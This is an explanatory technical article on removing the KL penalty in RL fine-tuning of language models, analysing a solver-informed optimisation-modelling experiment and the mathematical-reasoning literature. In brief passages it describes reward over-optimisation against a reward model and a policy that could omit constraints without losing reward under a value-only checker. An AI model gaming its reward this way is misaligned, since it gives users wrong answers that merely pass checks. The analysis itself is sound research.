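# Dropping the KL penalty in RL fine-tuning of language models: effects on diversity and on invalid output

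## What the KL penalty is and what dropping it leaves in place

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model writes answers to a set of prompts, each answer is scored, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Many versions of this training include a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before RL began. The distance is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Many recent recipes for mathematical reasoning omit the penalty, which may allow the model to try a wider range of solutions but may also lead to unusable output, such as programs that crash.

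A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and one token is drawn at random according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole output, so for any prompt the model defines a probability distribution over possible outputs. RL researchers call this distribution the policy. Each round of training samples one or more outputs for each prompt in a batch, then raises the probability of tokens in outputs that did better than expected and lowers it for tokens in outputs that did worse. The next round samples from the changed policy. Because there are no example answers to copy, the policy can learn only from the outputs it samples.

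### Learned rewards and checkable ones

In RL from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model of human preferences. The best-known early case is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their rankings. It then trained the policy against the reward model's scores. Because a reward model predicts human preferences imperfectly, a policy that optimises hard enough can find answers that score well but that people dislike. OpenAI added a KL penalty at every token to limit this over-optimisation.

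RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checker. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, used about 30,000 prompts, consisting of school and competition mathematics and instructions that a short program can check were followed. A correct output received 10 points and any other output received 0. *Solver-Informed RL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) applied RLVR to optimisation modelling, where a model must turn the description of a problem, such as planning deliveries, into equations and then into code for a solver. The checker runs the code and, in the first stage of training, gives 0.5 for the required tags, 1 for code that executes and 2 for the right optimal value.

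A checker is harder to fool than a reward model, which removes part of the original reason for the penalty. But a mathematics checker scores only mathematics, so it does nothing to protect the model's other abilities. *Tulu 3* kept the penalty and tried a range of strengths. Weaker penalties let the policy drift further from its starting point, and with more drift the average score across a broad set of benchmarks usually fell, though one comparison went the other way.

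### The penalised objective

Training tries to maximise

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is an output that the policy π generates for it, and r(x, y) is the reward for that output. E stands for the average over prompts and outputs. The reference model is π_ref, and β (beta) is a number, zero or larger, that sets the price of distance from it. The divergence is an average too:

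KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to output y after prompt x, π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for the same output, and the logarithm is natural. The log-ratio is positive for an output that the policy favours more than the reference model does and negative for one that it favours less. The average never falls below zero, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions agree. Because an output's probability is a product over tokens, its log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and each token has its own share of the bill.

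The KL penalty averages over the policy's own outputs, which makes it the reverse KL. It penalises the policy for producing outputs that the reference model would hardly ever produce. Forward KL averages over the reference model's outputs instead, so it penalises the policy for no longer producing outputs that the reference model would. The penalised objective has an exact optimum, which is the reference model's output distribution reweighted by reward, though practical training only moves the policy towards it.

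Suppose the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.02 at a certain position, and the policy now gives it 0.10. The log-ratio is log 5, or 1.61. At β = 0.005, the value that Chen and colleagues used, the penalty is about 0.008 each time such a token appears. For an output with fifty of them, the total is about 0.40.

Code that runs earns a reward of 1, so if those fifty departures turn a broken program into a working one, the policy comes out well ahead despite the 0.40 penalty. If they make no difference to the reward, the policy is 0.40 worse off. A small β therefore restrains the policy mainly where its choices barely affect the reward, and has less influence where they affect it strongly. This comparison is only a guide to size, since the algorithms rescale rewards before using them. The penalty for the token also applies only to outputs that contain it. Nine times in ten the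 policy writes something else at that position, and if those other tokens have lost probability in proportion, the average penalty there is nearer 0.0004.

The strength of the KL penalty depends on the size of β relative to the scale of the reward. *Tulu 3* gave 10 points for a correct answer, so a β of 0.05 there has about the same effect as 0.005 with a reward of 1. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, used a β of 0.04 with rewards rescaled to a standard deviation of one.

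### One score for every token

The reward comes once, at the end of an output, but the update requires an advantage for each token, which is an estimate of how much better the output did than expected. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, trains an extra network to predict the expected reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, replaces this network with a group of outputs sampled for the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each output's reward, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and uses the result as the advantage for every token of that output.

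If two of eight answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in the right answers gets an advantage of 1.73, and every token in the wrong ones gets −0.58. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, the advantages are zero and the reward contributes nothing to the policy update.

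REINFORCE++, the algorithm that Chen and colleagues built on, normalises over the whole training batch instead. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, argue that the standard deviation of four or eight rewards is too unstable to divide by. In the basic version of their method the KL penalty sits inside the advantage: a token's score, before normalisation, is the output's reward minus β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end. With β at zero the sum disappears, and all tokens of an output share one advantage, as they do in GRPO. (GRPO keeps its KL term outside the advantage, as a separate part of the loss.)

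Dropping the penalty therefore also removes the only part of the score that differed between tokens. *KTAE* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where a model solved a problem correctly but received no reward because the checker could not parse its final answer. GRPO then assigned the same negative advantage to every token, including those in the correct steps. Likewise, if a program reaches the right value, a superfluous line in it gets the same credit as the necessary lines.

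### Clipping and the penalty use different yardsticks

PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE++ all have a second restraint, and readers often confuse it with the KL penalty. Sampling is expensive, so these algorithms usually make several updates from one batch of outputs. After the first update the policy is no longer quite the policy that wrote the samples. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, dealt with this by clipping. For each token they take the ratio

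ρ = π(token) / π_old(token)

where π_old is the policy that produced the current samples, and they maximise

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where A is the advantage and the clip function holds ρ between the two limits. With ε at 0.2, once a good token has become 20 per cent more likely than it was at sampling time, a further rise earns nothing. Clipping "removes the incentive" to go further, in their words. It isn't a wall, because updates on behalf of other tokens can still carry this one past the limit. Nor does it protect mistakes: if a good token has become less likely, the minimum keeps the full pull back upwards.

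π_old is always recent, because the current policy replaces it at the start of each batch. Within a round, the limit is tight. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of a token at probability 0.01, which can rise only to 0.012. But the increases compound over rounds. At 20 per cent a round, the token in the earlier example rises from 0.02 to 0.10 in nine rounds. Clipping does not register this total rise, because it compares the policy only with the latest π_old. The KL penalty still adds a penalty of 1.61 times β whenever the token appears, for as long as the reference model stays fixed. The reference model can also be updated. In the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* sets out, the old policy is replaced at every step and the reference model only at the start of each outer iteration, which contains many steps.

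Setting β to zero removes only the penalty for distance from the reference model. *DAPO* drops the KL term but keeps clipping, and raises the upper clipping limit to 0.28. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), on mathematical reasoning with tools, also gives a clipped objective without a KL term. Sun and colleagues describe β = 0 as typical of recent mathematical work. Chen and colleagues list clipping limits of 0.20 and 0.28 for their training and say their "Without KL" variant omits KL regularisation, so that variant presumably still used clipping.

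How much clipping restrains the policy depends on the recipe. At the first update after sampling, the policy and π_old are identical, so every ratio equals 1 and clipping has no effect. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so its clipping never took effect. Without the KL penalty, little in that set-up would slow the policy except the size of the optimiser's steps. *DAPO* made sixteen updates per batch, so its clipping did restrain the policy. *Tulu 3* tried a higher learning rate on its 70-billion-parameter model and found that the divergence could rise sharply early in training and lower average scores, even with the penalty on. Two runs "without KL" may therefore differ considerably in how freely the policy moves.

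The literature's wording adds to the confusion. Schulman and colleagues tested a KL penalty as an alternative to clipping, but they measured it from π_old, so it is not the penalty that recent mathematics recipes drop. On seven simulated robotics tasks, clipping scored 0.82 on their normalised scale, the best KL-penalised version 0.74, and a version with neither −0.39. Chen and colleagues call π_old the "reference policy", and their printed formula for the KL term uses the ratio to π_old. Read literally, their penalty would be something like a second form of clipping. But they justify dropping it by saying that reasoning "may deviate significantly from the reference model distribution", which only makes sense if the reference model stays fixed over many updates. They probably mean a fixed model, though the printed formulas do not confirm this.

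### Measures of diversity and validity

Entropy is the easiest measure of variety to compute. At one position it equals −Σ p log p, summed over the vocabulary, where p is each token's probability. Researchers average it over the positions in sampled text. It is zero when the policy puts all its probability on one token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. *DAPO* reports that entropy dropped quickly in early runs with plain PPO and GRPO, while the samples for some prompts became nearly identical, and calls this entropy collapse. Entropy measures variation in tokens rather than ideas, so a policy that phrases one proof ten ways can still have fairly high entropy.

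A measure closer to the purpose is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If a single sample succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

averaged over problems. In practice researchers draw n samples (n at least k), count the c correct ones, and compute 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A policy that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 50 per cent at k = 1 and still 50 per cent at k = 16. One that solves every problem three times in ten scores 30 per cent at k = 1 and 99.7 per cent at k = 16.

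Hu and colleagues found a real gap of this kind when comparing normalisation methods. They trained on 30 competition problems and tested on the next year's. The REINFORCE++ model scored 2.5 per cent at k = 1 and 40 per cent at k = 16. Sixteen tries at 2.5 per cent can yield at most 40 per cent, so the few successes must have been spread very thinly over many problems. The GRPO model, which had nearly memorised its training set, scored 0.0 and 0.4 per cent.

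"Diversity" can mean two things here. Per-prompt diversity is how much several samples for the same prompt differ from one another. Novelty is how far outputs depart from what the reference model would have produced, whether or not they differ from one another. Suppose a problem has ten possible methods, and the reference model uses one of them 91 per cent of the time and each of the other nine 1 per cent of the time. The table compares the reference model with three policies that training might produce, measuring per-prompt diversity by entropy over methods and novelty by KL divergence.

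| Behaviour | Entropy over methods | KL from the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0 |
| Uses all ten methods equally | 2.30 | 1.85 |
| Always uses the favourite | 0 | 0.09 |
| Always uses one of the rare methods | 0 | 4.61 |

The policy in the last row is the most novel and has no diversity. A policy that always uses the favourite also has no diversity, yet its KL penalty would be very small. The penalty would be twenty times as large for the policy that spreads its probability evenly. A model's distance from its reference model is therefore not evidence that its samples vary.

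An invalid generation is an output that cannot be used, regardless of the idea behind it, such as code that fails to run, an answer without a required tag, or an optimisation model with no feasible solution. The usual measure for programs is the execution rate, which Chen and colleagues define as the percentage of generated solutions that compile and return a valid result. Accuracy cannot exceed the execution rate, but it can be lower, because a program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem.

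Mathematics benchmarks rarely report anything comparable. They count a badly formatted answer as wrong, so the accuracy figure doesn't separate formatting errors from wrong answers. The effect of formatting can be large. *Tulu 3* reports that, on one competition benchmark, extracting the final answer more leniently sometimes raised the same model's scores by up to 10 points.

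## The experiment on optimisation models: execution rates with full, partial and no KL penalty

Chen and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: one with the KL penalty on every token, one with the penalty on only part of each output, and one with no penalty. On OptMATH, the hardest of their benchmarks, 89 per cent of the programs ran after training with the full penalty and 73 per cent after training without it, but the share of correct answers hardly changed.

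### Training on answers, without example programs

Solving an optimisation problem means finding the quantities that make some total as small or as large as possible within stated limits. In one of the test problems, a company must deliver at least 200 tyres. A plane carries 10 tyres a trip for $1,000 and a truck carries 6 for $700. The company has $22,000, may not make more plane trips than truck trips, and wants the fewest total trips (the answer is 26). The language model has to reply in three tagged segments. In the think segment it identifies the decisions, the objective and the constraints, in the model segment it writes them as mathematics, and in the python segment it turns the mathematics into code for Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver.

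Chen and colleagues built their training set from 686 textbook cases and a list of 100 industrial scenarios. They used language models to write similar problems, make them harder and judge whether the results made sense. A model then attempted each problem under ten prompts, each describing a slightly different expert, and the answer was chosen by a vote among the attempts. The vote compared the optimal values, the direction (minimise or maximise) and the numbers of binary and integer variables. The researchers discarded problems that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model solved at least eight times in ten, which left about 70,000, and drew 10,000 of these at random.

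Each training record holds a question and a number, but no program. The researchers also skipped the usual earlier stage of training the model to imitate worked examples. The policy's knowledge of Gurobi therefore came from before RL, and the only correct code in its RL training was code it had generated.

The reward strongly favoured code that runs. In the first stage, a properly tagged answer earns 0.5 if its code crashes, 1.5 if the code runs but finds the wrong value, and 3.5 if it is correct. A second stage adds another point for a correct answer that uses more advanced techniques, such as binary variables, nonlinear terms or "Big-M" constraints, in which a large constant switches another constraint on or off. The checker looks for these in the LP file, a text file that lists the variables and constraints the solver received. The arm without a KL penalty appears from the description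 to have had the same reward, so it too lost at least a point whenever its code crashed.

Each batch held 128 problems with eight outputs apiece, and one pass through the training set took about 78 batches.

### Partial KL

The middle arm used Partial KL, the researchers' own design. Reasoning, they argue, needs freedom to move far from the reference model, while equations and code need to keep to strict forms. So they charge the penalty only on the last two segments. For token t it is

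KL_t = ρ_t − log ρ_t − 1, if the token is in the model or python segment

KL_t = 0, if the token is in the think segment

where ρ_t is a ratio of two policies' probabilities for the token. The expression is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, whereas a plain log-ratio can be negative for a single token. Its average over outputs from the policy in the denominator of ρ is exactly a KL divergence.

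As printed, ρ is the same ratio to π_old that clipping uses, although the researchers probably mean a ratio to a fixed reference model. In either case, the direction of the ratio affects the size of the penalty. A token that has become five times more likely has ρ = 5 and a penalty of 2.39β. GRPO puts the reference model in the numerator instead, so the same token would have ρ = 0.2 and a penalty of 0.81β.

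The paper is also inconsistent about where the KL penalty is applied, which affects what "partial" means. The printed formula subtracts the penalty from the reward, but the training settings list a "KL loss coefficient", which suggests a separate term in the loss. If the penalty is part of the reward and, as in the basic version of REINFORCE++, each token's return includes all later penalties, then reasoning that leads to unfamiliar code is still penalised for that code, even though the think segment is nominally exempt. The reasoning tokens are fully exempt, as the argument for Partial KL requires, only if the penalty is a separate loss term.

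Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025) based the version with full KL on PPO and REINFORCE++, and the version without KL on *DAPO*, according to the slides for their conference presentation, *Solver-Informed Reinforcement Learning*.

### The results

All figures in the table are percentages. Accuracy is the share of problems for which a single sampled program returned the correct optimal value to within one part in a million.

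| Benchmark (number of problems) | Measure | Full KL | Partial KL | No KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptMATH (193) | Accuracy | 26.9 | 29.0 | 27.5 |
| | Execution rate | 89.1 | 88.1 | 72.5 |
| IndustryOR (100) | Accuracy | 30.0 | 33.0 | 29.0 |
| | Execution rate | 95.0 | 96.0 | 87.0 |
| MAMO Complex (211) | Accuracy | 58.3 | 62.1 | 57.8 |
| | Execution rate | 97.6 | 97.2 | 94.8 |
| NL4OPT (245) | Accuracy | 95.1 | 96.3 | 92.7 |
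| | Execution rate | 99.2 | 100.0 | 97.1 |

The gap vanishes on a fifth benchmark, MAMO Easy, which has 652 school-level problems. Every program ran when the model was trained without the penalty, and 99.7 per cent ran when it was trained with the full penalty. NL4OPT consists mainly of linear problems, MAMO Complex is at undergraduate level, IndustryOR comes from industrial practice, and OptMATH includes nonlinear problems and other difficult types. Removing the penalty lowered execution rates mainly on the two benchmarks where all three arms did worst. A likely reason is that simple linear problems need only a few Gurobi commands, which even a policy that has drifted a long way can probably still use correctly.

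The execution rate with partial KL was within two problems of the rate with full KL on every set in the table, so leaving the reasoning unpenalised did no visible harm to the code. However, the experiment does not show whether it matters where the penalty is applied, because no arm penalised the reasoning alone or used a smaller β across the whole output. The benefit might come from having some penalty rather than from having it on the equations and code.

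The differences between the three arms are small compared with how much all of them improved in training. In a separate test, the starting model solved 4.1 per cent of OptMATH and 17.1 per cent of MAMO Complex, and RL without any KL penalty raised these figures to 27.5 and 57.8 per cent. Chen and colleagues give no execution rate for the starting model, so the 72.5 per cent on OptMATH without the penalty could be either a fall or a rise. If the starting model's programs ran, say, 90 per cent of the time, training without the penalty made it worse at writing valid code. If they ran half the time, it improved, but less than the other two arms did.

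The crashes clearly did not lead to a higher reward on new problems. Assuming every output had its tags, the table implies an average stage-one reward per OptMATH problem of 1.96 with Partial KL, 1.93 with full KL and 1.78 with no KL. The reward was also lower with no KL than with full KL on IndustryOR and MAMO Complex, even though the model trained without KL had only the reward to maximise. Whether it also received less reward on the training problems is unknown. If it did not, it had learned habits that worked in training but failed elsewhere.

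### Later versions of the figures

These numbers come from the May 2025 version of the paper, which Chen and colleagues revised that December. An online summary of the paper gives different execution rates for OptMATH, 92.2 per cent with Partial KL and 80.1 per cent without KL. Those percentages fit 153 and 133 programs out of 166, the size of a shorter edition of OptMATH that Chen and colleagues use on the web page for their released models. For IndustryOR, the summary gives the same rates as the May version, 96 and 87 per cent. On this evidence, the OptMATH gap between Partial KL and no KL shrinks from about 16 points to 12, which is still large.

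Chen and colleagues report in the final abstract that a 32-billion-parameter version beats DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o3 on most of the benchmarks. The three-way comparison of May covers only the 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model solves 45.8 per cent of the shorter OptMATH, against 30.5 per cent for the smaller. A model that is better at writing Gurobi code may depend less on a penalty to keep that code valid, but the 7-billion-parameter results can't show whether this is true.

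### How much weight the differences can bear

A benchmark is a small sample of possible problems, so part of any gap between two arms is due to chance. The standard error measures the typical size of that part, and a gap of more than about two standard errors is hard to attribute to chance. The estimates below treat the arms as if they were tested on separate sets of problems, but all were tested on the same set, so the true standard errors are probably somewhat smaller.

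Without the KL penalty, 140 of 193 programs ran on OptMATH, compared with 172 with full KL and 170 with Partial KL. The gap of 30 to 32 problems is about 16 percentage points, with a standard error of about 4 points. That is too large to plausibly be explained by luck in the choice of problems. On IndustryOR, the gap is 8 or 9 problems out of 100, about twice its standard error, which is suggestive evidence of a real difference. On MAMO Complex, the gap is 5 or 6 problems out of 211, which could easily be due to chance.

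On each of the three hard sets, the models' accuracies differ by at most 4.3 points, while the standard errors range from 4.6 to 6.5 points. Across the three sets' 504 problems, the Partial KL model solved 220, the full KL model 205 and the model without KL 204, so Partial KL leads by about one standard error. It also comes first on every set, which is some evidence that it improves accuracy, but this evidence is much weaker than the evidence that dropping the penalty makes more programs fail.

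The test answers were unreliable. Chen and colleagues report that they corrected four of the test sets in September 2025, and that their 7-billion-parameter model's score on MAMO Complex fell from 62.1 to 51.7 per cent as a result. The score of a rival model of the same size fell by about as much. This drop is more than twice the largest accuracy gap between the KL designs. Wrong answers in the test sets affect execution rates less, since a program can run even if the answer key is wrong.

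These error estimates don't account for chance variation between training runs. RL runs with identical settings can produce different models, because the outputs are sampled randomly and early differences affect later updates. Chen and colleagues give one figure per arm and no spread across runs, so they seem to have trained each arm once. A single unlucky run without the penalty would lower the execution rate on OptMATH, IndustryOR and MAMO Complex together, because the same trained model was tested on all three. Agreement across the benchmarks therefore does little to rule out an unlucky run. The training fitted on one machine with eight H100 processors, so a well-equipped laboratory could have repeated it a few times.

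Chen and colleagues also trained one model with only the stage-one reward and another with only the stage-two reward. On MAMO Complex these scored 55.0 and 58.3 per cent. The full KL and no KL models also fell within that range, while the main model scored 62.1 per cent. The main model's partial KL penalty and two-stage reward may both help. The main run could also have turned out well by chance, and any rerun, with or without a change of design, would have scored nearer 58. On OptMATH the stage-two reward alone did better than the main model, with 31.1 per cent. The paper lists no execution rates for these two variants, so it is impossible to tell what the execution point in the reward contributed.

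### Accuracy among programs that run

If 32 more programs fail and the number of correct answers stays the same, then the programs that do run must be right more often. Dividing accuracy by execution rate gives the share of running programs that are correct, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Full KL | Partial KL | No KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptMATH | 30.2 | 32.9 | 37.9 |
| IndustryOR | 31.6 | 34.4 | 33.3 |
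| MAMO Complex | 59.7 | 63.9 | 61.0 |
| NL4OPT | 95.9 | 96.3 | 95.4 |

The OptMATH row fits the idea that the policy without a KL penalty finds better formulations through exploration but loses some of them to code that fails to run. If the extra failures had hit the full KL model's running programs at random, its 52 correct answers would have dropped to about 42. The model without KL had 53. The difference of 11 problems would then be the gain from exploration hidden by the failures, and fixing the crashes would make accuracy jump.

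But failures are seldom random. The policy without the penalty could be no better at formulating problems, with all its extra failures falling on hard problems that the full KL model gets wrong anyway. The full KL model produced 172 running programs, 52 of them correct. If 32 of the wrong ones had crashed instead, 52 out of 140 would be correct, or 37.1 per cent. That would account for nearly all of the observed rise without any improvement in modelling. This explanation is plausible because 120 of the 172 running programs were wrong, and a problem that calls for unfamiliar mathematics often calls for unfamiliar Gurobi commands as well.

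The other benchmarks provide little evidence for the hidden gain. Without KL, the programs that run are slightly more accurate than under full KL on IndustryOR and MAMO Complex, slightly less accurate on NL4OPT, and less accurate than under Partial KL on all three. Even on OptMATH, the 7.6-point lead over full KL is only about 1.4 standard errors. Results for individual problems would settle much of this. One could compare accuracy on only the problems where both models' programs ran, or fix the syntax of the failed programs by hand and run them again.

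### A crash and a missing constraint

Chen and colleagues show outputs from all three models for two IndustryOR problems. In the first, a factory has to make 2,000 units of a product as cheaply as possible, using any of four devices.

| Device | Set-up cost (yuan) | Cost per unit (yuan) | Capacity (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 20 | 900 |
| B | 920 | 24 | 1,000 |
| C | 800 | 16 | 1,200 |
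| D | 700 | 28 | 1,600 |

The cheapest plan makes 1,200 units on device C, its full capacity, for 800 + 1,200 × 16 = 20,000 yuan, and the other 800 units on device A for 1,000 + 800 × 20 = 17,000 yuan. The total is 37,000 yuan.

The problem is tricky because the factory pays a set-up cost only for the devices it uses. The standard method gives each device a binary variable, which is 1 if the device is on and 0 if it is off. The objective multiplies the set-up cost by this variable, and a constraint limits the device's output to its capacity times the variable, so a device that is off makes nothing. The full KL and partial KL programs both use this method.

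For each device, the program from the model trained without the KL penalty adds the set-up cost times (x > 0) to the objective, where x is the number of units made. This would work if x were an ordinary number, because Python treats a true comparison as 1 and a false one as 0. But x is a Gurobi variable, which has no value until the solver has finished. Python cannot compare it with zero in this way, so the program stops with an error. Replacing > with >= would not fix the program, because Gurobi treats that comparison as a constraint, not a number.

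The comparison in this code serves as a switch for the set-up cost, although Chen and colleagues describe the code in their slides as an attempt to force the decision variables above zero. The policy got the economics of the problem right but failed to express them in a form Gurobi accepts. Under the stage-one reward, such a program earns 0.5. A program that left out set-up costs would run and earn 1.5, despite returning the wrong answer of 35,200 yuan.

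The second problem is about moving 1,800 units of goods by truck, van, motorcycle and electric vehicle. At least ten trips must use a truck, total pollution may not exceed 2,000 units, and the company wants to use either vans or electric vehicles but not both. Chen and colleagues chose this case to show that reasoning improves when the penalty does not apply to it. The Partial KL model introduces a binary variable for the choice between vans and electric vehicles. The model without KL omits this constraint from both its reasoning and its equations.

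This is odd evidence for free reasoning. The model trained without KL also had no penalty on its reasoning, yet it was the only one that missed the point. The full KL model, whose reasoning was penalised, also introduced a binary variable for the choice. One sampled answer per model is hardly enough to settle the question anyway.

The omission would not have changed the answer. Both the full KL model and the one without KL treat the objective as minimising pollution. Ten truck trips, the minimum, carry 1,000 units of goods and cause 1,000 units of pollution. Fourteen trips by electric vehicle carry another 840 and cause none. No plan can pollute less, and this one uses no vans, so it happens to satisfy the missing constraint. A checker that compares optimal values would pass the faulty formulation, provided the code followed the equations. The reward in this experiment relies on such a comparison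 and uses the LP file only for the bonus. A policy could therefore start omitting constraints without losing reward on problems like this one.

### The explanation offered for the failures

Chen and colleagues attribute the lower execution rate to wider exploration, which can lead to "introducing irrelevant constraints from the problem background". The two cases they print show other errors instead. In the first, the policy misuses the solver's Python interface, and in the second, it omits a relevant constraint.

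An irrelevant constraint does not necessarily stop a program from running, either. Suppose that a model of the four devices wrongly required all of them to be switched on. The factory would pay the set-up costs of B and D unnecessarily, and the program would return 38,620 yuan, which would count as a successful execution even though the answer was wrong. An irrelevant constraint lowers the execution rate only if it makes the problem impossible. For example, if every device had to run at full capacity, the factory would produce 4,700 units when the total must be 2,000, and the solver would report that no solution exists.

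Sorting the failures would therefore test the explanation. If most of the 53 failed OptMATH programs were free of coding errors but described impossible problems, stray constraints would be a good candidate for the cause. If most crashed, as the device program did, the fault would be in the code. The researchers give only the combined rate. The distinction also matters for the reward, which as printed gives its execution point to code that is "executable". Code that runs to the end and reports an impossible problem might well earn that point without returning a valid result, in which case training did little to discourage it.

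Chen and colleagues offer no measurements for the exploration half of their explanation. They say that Partial KL preserves "reasoning diversity", but they do not report the entropy of the three policies, pass@k for any k above 1, or how many different formulations each model produces for a problem. They sampled five and ten answers per problem when comparing voting methods, but only from Qwen models that had not been through their RL training. Sampling the three trained models in the same way would have given a first estimate of per-prompt diversity. They base the idea that reasoning explores more widely without the penalty on two recipes from mathematical reasoning, one of which is *DAPO*.

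## The case for dropping the penalty in mathematical reasoning

*DAPO* drops the KL penalty, arguing briefly that it is unnecessary when training a model to reason at length. RLHF is meant to change a model's behaviour while keeping the model close to where it started, but training for long reasoning can move it much further.

Length accounts for part of that movement. The reasoning models that He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, started from write more than 10,000 tokens on average for each problem in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. To write that much, a policy that began as an ordinary model has to carry on at many points where the reference model would have stopped, and each of these choices adds to the divergence. The divergence of an output is also a sum over its tokens, so long answers tend to cost more than short ones. (GRPO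 averages its penalty over the tokens of an answer, which removes the second effect but not the first.)

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue from the type of reward instead. In RLHF, the reward model learns from answers that the reference model wrote, so the penalty keeps the policy close to that model, where the scores are reliable. A rule-based checker is as accurate for strange reasoning as for familiar reasoning, so the penalty isn't needed to keep its scores reliable. The argument is good, but it does not address the loss of broader abilities that *Tulu 3* usually found when the policy drifted further from the reference model.

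Dropping the penalty also saves compute and memory. To calculate it, the reference model has to process every sampled output, which means keeping a second copy of the weights in memory. For a model with 32 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, the copy takes 64 gigabytes. *Magistral* (2025), the report on Mistral AI's reasoning models, calls this overhead "unjustified" because under GRPO the policy diverges substantially with or without the penalty.

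The arguments in *DAPO* and *Magistral* are similar but lead to different predictions. Removing the penalty should raise accuracy if the penalty keeps the policy from reaching good solutions. If the policy moves away from the reference model regardless, removing the penalty should save computing time and change little else. Both could be true at different values of β, so the choice must be based on comparisons between training runs.

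### Who tested the choice

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models with plain PPO and no KL term. It made exactly one policy update per batch of samples, so clipping never took effect either. Training was stable at sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, although the length of the largest model's answers fluctuated. This is strong evidence that mathematical training can work without either the KL penalty or clipping. The 32-billion-parameter model also beat DeepSeek's R1-Zero model built on the same base, in a tenth of the training steps, but the two runs also differed in algorithm and reward, so the KL term may not explain the gap.

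Their ablation, a comparison that changes one component at a time, provides more direct evidence. It showed that the penalty significantly restricted the growth in response length, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results. That supports the claim that long reasoning conflicts with staying close to the reference model. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because a longer answer is not always a better one. For example, Liu and colleagues found that dividing by answer length, as GRPO does, encourages long wrong answers.

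He et al. ran the other ablation, training in stages with a higher limit on answer length each time. They found that the penalty held back test scores, especially in the later stages. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* adds that in this experiment, which used a 7-billion-parameter model, the divergence fell quickly towards zero and accuracy on AIME 2024 levelled off. The policy must already have moved away from the reference model for the divergence to fall, so the penalty was apparently undoing some of what the model had learned.

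He and colleagues also describe how the penalty can grow stronger unintentionally. Prompts whose answers are all correct or all wrong add nothing to the reward part of the update, but they still add to the KL part. As a model improves, more prompts get only correct answers, so the same β gives the penalty more weight relative to the reward. The researchers filtered these prompts out, but a simpler GRPO recipe that keeps them would strengthen the penalty as training went on.

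The other recipes give reasons for dropping the penalty but do not isolate its effect. Liu and colleagues set β to zero throughout and cite Hu, Zhang and colleagues for the possible gain in performance. *Magistral* justifies dropping the penalty by the compute it saves. *DAPO* lists how much each of its techniques adds to accuracy on AIME 2024, from 30 per cent with plain GRPO to 50 per cent, but the list does not include removing the KL term. It attributes the increase in entropy and in the variety of samples to raising the upper clipping limit. That change added 2 points to accuracy, while filtering out prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong added 8. *DAPO*'s success is therefore poor evidence about the penalty, though later papers often cite it as the reason for leaving the penalty out.

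Some successful recipes kept the KL penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* reports substantial improvements from recipes that kept it, including Light-R1 and Logic-RL, and lists SRPO and MiMo among those that dropped it.

By 2026, omitting the KL penalty had become routine. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PrAg-PO*, call this a "common practice", citing *DAPO*, the 2025 algorithm GSPO and the method of Liu and colleagues, and they omit the penalty from their own method. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, note that Prime-RL, a popular training library, seems to have removed its KL loss entirely. However, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, treat training without KL as a baseline and try to beat it with a corrected penalty.

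### Strong penalties and weak ones

Lu and colleagues trained with GRPO at two penalty strengths, β = 0.001 and β = 0.04. The stronger penalty delayed training collapse, a sharp fall in accuracy after a long period of improvement, but it also kept accuracy substantially lower. They show these results as curves without giving the numbers. The experiment shows that a penalty can be too strong, but because neither setting was zero, it leaves open whether a weak penalty is worse than none.

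Their main results come closer to that comparison. The table gives the percentage of all test questions that each of three small models answered correctly. The *DAPO* arm has no KL term, but it also has a higher upper clipping limit.

| Starting model | GRPO, β = 0.001 | *DAPO* arm, no KL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 48.4 | 49.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.5 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 54.1 | 60.7 |

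The first two gaps are about one point and the third is nearly seven. Since two things changed at once, the change to the KL term could explain all of the gain, some of it or none, and it could even have lowered the scores. Lu and colleagues also picked the best checkpoint of each run, so the table doesn't show how long each recipe stayed stable.

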